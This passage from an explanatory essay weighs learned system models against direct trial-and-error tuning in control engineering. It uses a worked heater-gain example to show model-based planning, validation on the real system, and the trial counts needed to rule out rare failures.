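Correcting a model with new data still requires trials. Parthasarathy and colleagues retrained on 500 simulated runs for PointMaze, 1,920 for Wall and 6,000 for PushT. Solvay's engineers needed two to six iterations of three runs each to tune a controller with a few settings. If a machine already works, has few settings and can safely run a little worse for a while, direct tuning is hard to beat. If a bad trial could destroy the machine, the engineer needs robust control or a penalty for leaving the range covered by the data, and has to accept a more conservative policy.

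A learned model becomes more worthwhile when the system has to serve many goals. At 18 runs per goal, tuning for 100 goals would take 1,800 runs, roughly as many as retraining the Wall model. A planner can then use that model for a new goal without further runs, as Sobal and colleagues' planner did in unfamiliar mazes. A model fitted to one goal loses this advantage. The comparison of run counts is also rough, because a chemical plant and a simulated room are very different systems.

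The choice of method also depends on the kind of error. When the error is mostly variance, fitting a model makes good use of the data, and the engineer can calculate an error range for robust control. When the model class is badly wrong in ways that nobody can describe, a penalty based on disagreement between models may miss the error, and trials on the real system are more reliable evidence if there is only one goal.

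A model can also help an engineer detect a change that leaves the cost the same. In the doubling system with a gain of 2.67, the cost is 1.8 with either the worn heater (b = 0.5) or a new one (b = 1), so an engineer who watches only the cost would not notice the replacement. But the state tends to keep its sign from one step to the next with the worn heater and to change sign with the new one. An engineer who compares each reading with a model's prediction would see the difference within a few dozen steps, recalculate the gain as 2 and reduce the cost to 1.

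### Planning with the model and testing the result

An engineer can use a model to propose policies and accept one only after it has performed well on the real system. Suppose the true value of b is 0.55, but the engineer knows only that the state doubles and that b lies between 0.5 and 1. The engineer can start safely with the robust gain of 2.67, which has a cost of 1.40. After 1,000 steps at that gain, the engineer can estimate b to within about 0.01, calculate a new gain of about 3.64 and predict a cost of 1.00. The new gain would be unstable if b were above 0.82, but the estimate is now precise enough to rule that out.

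The engineer then runs the new gain for another 1,000 steps, which measures its cost to within about 4.5%. If the cost is close to 1.00, the engineer keeps the new gain. If it is 1.3, the engineer returns to 2.67 and knows that the model is missing something. This takes two runs, compared with at least ten for iterative feedback tuning. A wrong model can waste a trial, but its predictions alone can't lead the engineer to accept a bad policy.

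A policy that passes this test on one machine may fail on another, or when conditions change. Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of succeeding in all of 100 trials, and the engineer would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. When a single failure would be a disaster, the engineer needs good evidence about the model's errors before the first trial.
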